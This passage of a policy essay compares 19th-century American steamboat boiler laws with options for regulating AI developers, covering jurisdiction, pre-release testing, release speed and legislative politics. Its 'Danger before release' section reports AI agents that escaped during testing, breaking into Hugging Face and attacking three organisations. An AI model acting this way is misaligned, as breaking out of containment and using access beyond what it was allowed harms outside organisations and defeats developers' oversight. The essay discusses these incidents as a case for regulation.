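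A developer can train a model in one country, run it in another and serve customers in a third. American inspectors can't enter a foreign data centre without permission. An American court may be able to order a foreign developer to pay damages, but collecting them is difficult if the company has no property in the United States. Inspection and liability are therefore weakest against companies with no American business.

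Congress later regulated foreign ships without inspecting them abroad. *An act to regulate the carriage of passengers by sea* (1882) barred ships from bringing emigrants to American ports unless the ships had provided the required accommodations for the whole voyage. Shipowners who wanted the American trade therefore had to meet American standards even in the middle of the Atlantic. Congress could similarly bar foreign developers from selling to Americans unless the developers had met safety standards during training. This rule would not cover developers that gave up American customers, or foreign models that Americans could download for free.

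A government can also act because the harm happened on its territory. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission wanted to know whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's escaped agents had hit any organisations based in the EU. If they had, the Commission would have a stronger reason to act, but only after the damage was done.

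American states face a similar problem. JD Supra's *AI Trends for 2026* describes a federal order that criticises some state AI laws for regulating beyond state borders and authorises the Justice Department to challenge them. A federal law would avoid that conflict, as the steamboat acts did on rivers running through many states.

### Danger before release

A boiler could not scald anyone until it was fired, so Congress could safely wait to inspect it until just before its first use. But AI agents have already done damage during testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Stanciuc reports that Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. A developer might also use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it.

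This difference matters little for negligence or strict liability, because neither requires the developer to have sold anything, but it seriously weakens any inspection system that starts at release. The research exemption in the EU's AI Act may leave a similar gap, but Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg's sources, reports that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission adopts that reading, it could hold developers responsible for dangerous tests even though research is exempt. As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies to its questions.

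Legislators could instead require an inspection before a training run, to check the developer's security, monitoring and plans for containing the model. The 1852 act offers a precedent, because Congress regulated boiler iron before anyone had made it into a boiler. Lindsey concludes from the steamboat acts that an AI law should cover how people deploy and use models, as well as how developers build them. The break-ins are a reason to pay equal attention to the period before release.

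An inspector can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so further checks would have to follow during training. Requiring permission for every experiment would also slow safety research. A narrower rule could cover only experiments in which capable agents might reach other people's computers.

### Fourteen years between the acts

Congress took fourteen years to replace the weak inspection system of 1838, and boiler explosions killed about 1,560 people on the western rivers in that time. Leading AI developers now release new models within weeks of each other. A developer that released a model every two months would release 84 in fourteen years. It would release fifteen in the two and a half years or so that Frederick King's lawsuit over the *New World* took. Even a verifier who reported every six months would have to cover three models in each report.

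Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* argues that earlier technologies spread slowly enough for governments to catch up, and gives the example of the spindle, which took almost 120 years to spread outside Europe. Its view that progress towards human-like AI was not especially fast is now out of date, but its point about time has become stronger. The steamboat fits the argument less well because it spread quickly. Steamboat tonnage on the western rivers grew sixfold between 1825 and 1838, and the average boat was a little over three years old. Congress could still write lasting rules because each new boat closely resembled the one it replaced. The engine had reached its mature form by the end of the 1830s, so boiler standards written in 1852 still suited a boat that was new in 1860. By contrast, a test designed for one AI model may miss what the next one can do.

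Rapid change in AI weakens inspection most, especially where the law sets the test in advance. It also weakens negligence law, because a court may be deciding what was reasonable for a model that the developer replaced years earlier. Strict liability doesn't specify any precautions, so less of it needs updating. But it may deter managers less if a judgment could arrive after they have left the company.

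An agency with the power to revise its own rules would help. The 1852 act gave supervising inspectors some of this power, although Congress fixed the boiler standards itself. The inspectors met at least once a year to make rules for the inspection boards, and they could change the rules for how boats passed each other whenever safety required. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* argues that insurers can adapt faster than governments because their profits depend on judging risk accurately. Insurers can rewrite a policy every year, but so far many have used that freedom to exclude AI from coverage.

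Inspectors could also check each substantially new model instead of visiting on fixed dates. A two-week inspection would take up nearly a quarter of a two-month release cycle. In the earlier hypothetical, where a week's delay costs the developer $300 million, each inspection would cost it $600 million. Even if society lost that whole amount, the inspection would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by more than 0.06 percentage points. A developer would still object, particularly if its rivals didn't have to wait.

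### Where the comparison holds

The politics of the steamboat acts are easier to apply to AI than the engineering. Louis Hunter thought that "the shock of individual disasters" moved legislators more than any calculation of risk. In 1824 the *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour and killed 13 people, and a House bill to look into outlawing high-pressure boilers soon followed. After the *Helen McGregor* explosion killed about 60 people near Memphis in 1830, the federal government paid for the Franklin Institute's experiments. Congress passed the 1852 act 33 days after the wreck of the *Henry Clay* on the Hudson, which killed at least 70.

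*Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, reports that seven boiler explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the act. That toll looks too high, since the figures from Langlois and colleagues imply about 238 deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852. The entry's total may include explosions elsewhere or other kinds of accident.

A disaster seems to help legislation most when a bill already exists. The Senate had passed one before the *Moselle* exploded in 1838, and it is unlikely that anyone drafted all 44 sections of the 1852 act in 33 days. Legislators who want a good AI law after a disaster should work out its details beforehand.

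Public shock doesn't always lead to inspection. Bartrip notes that Parliament passed laws covering boilers on passenger steamships and railways but did not require regular inspection of factory boilers. Their owners could point to private inspectors as an alternative, and AI developers could point to their voluntary safety commitments in the same way.

East-coast steamboat owners tended to resist the 1852 bill, while western owners wanted a new inspection system that the government would pay for. Owners also pushed for engineers to be licensed. Langlois and colleagues suggest that licensing may have moved some of the cost of training and selecting engineers onto the government and the engineers themselves. It could also have stopped owners from undercutting each other by hiring unqualified men. An AI developer may likewise support rules that bind its rivals and oppose those that cost it most,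 so its support for a bill is weak evidence that the bill is strict.

California's recent AI bills show the effect of political pressure. Lindsey reports that an early version of S.B. 1047 covered any model likely to perform as well as those above the bill's computing threshold, but political pressure removed this clause by the summer of 2024. The governor vetoed the bill anyway. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) explains that its replacement, S.B. 53, requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards but limits financial penalties to $1 million. The developer in the earlier example would lose that much from about 34 minutes of delay.

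Like the 1838 steamboat act, S.B. 53 requires information without setting a strong standard. Lindsey is right that vagueness weakened the 1838 act, but wrong that it was equally vague about lifeboats. The U.S. Congress required steamers of up to 200 tons at sea or on the large lakes to carry two boats, each able to hold at least twenty people. It was much less exact about boilers, the main danger it meant to address. Similarly, a developer could publish a detailed account of its safeguards without having to show that they would contain an agent.
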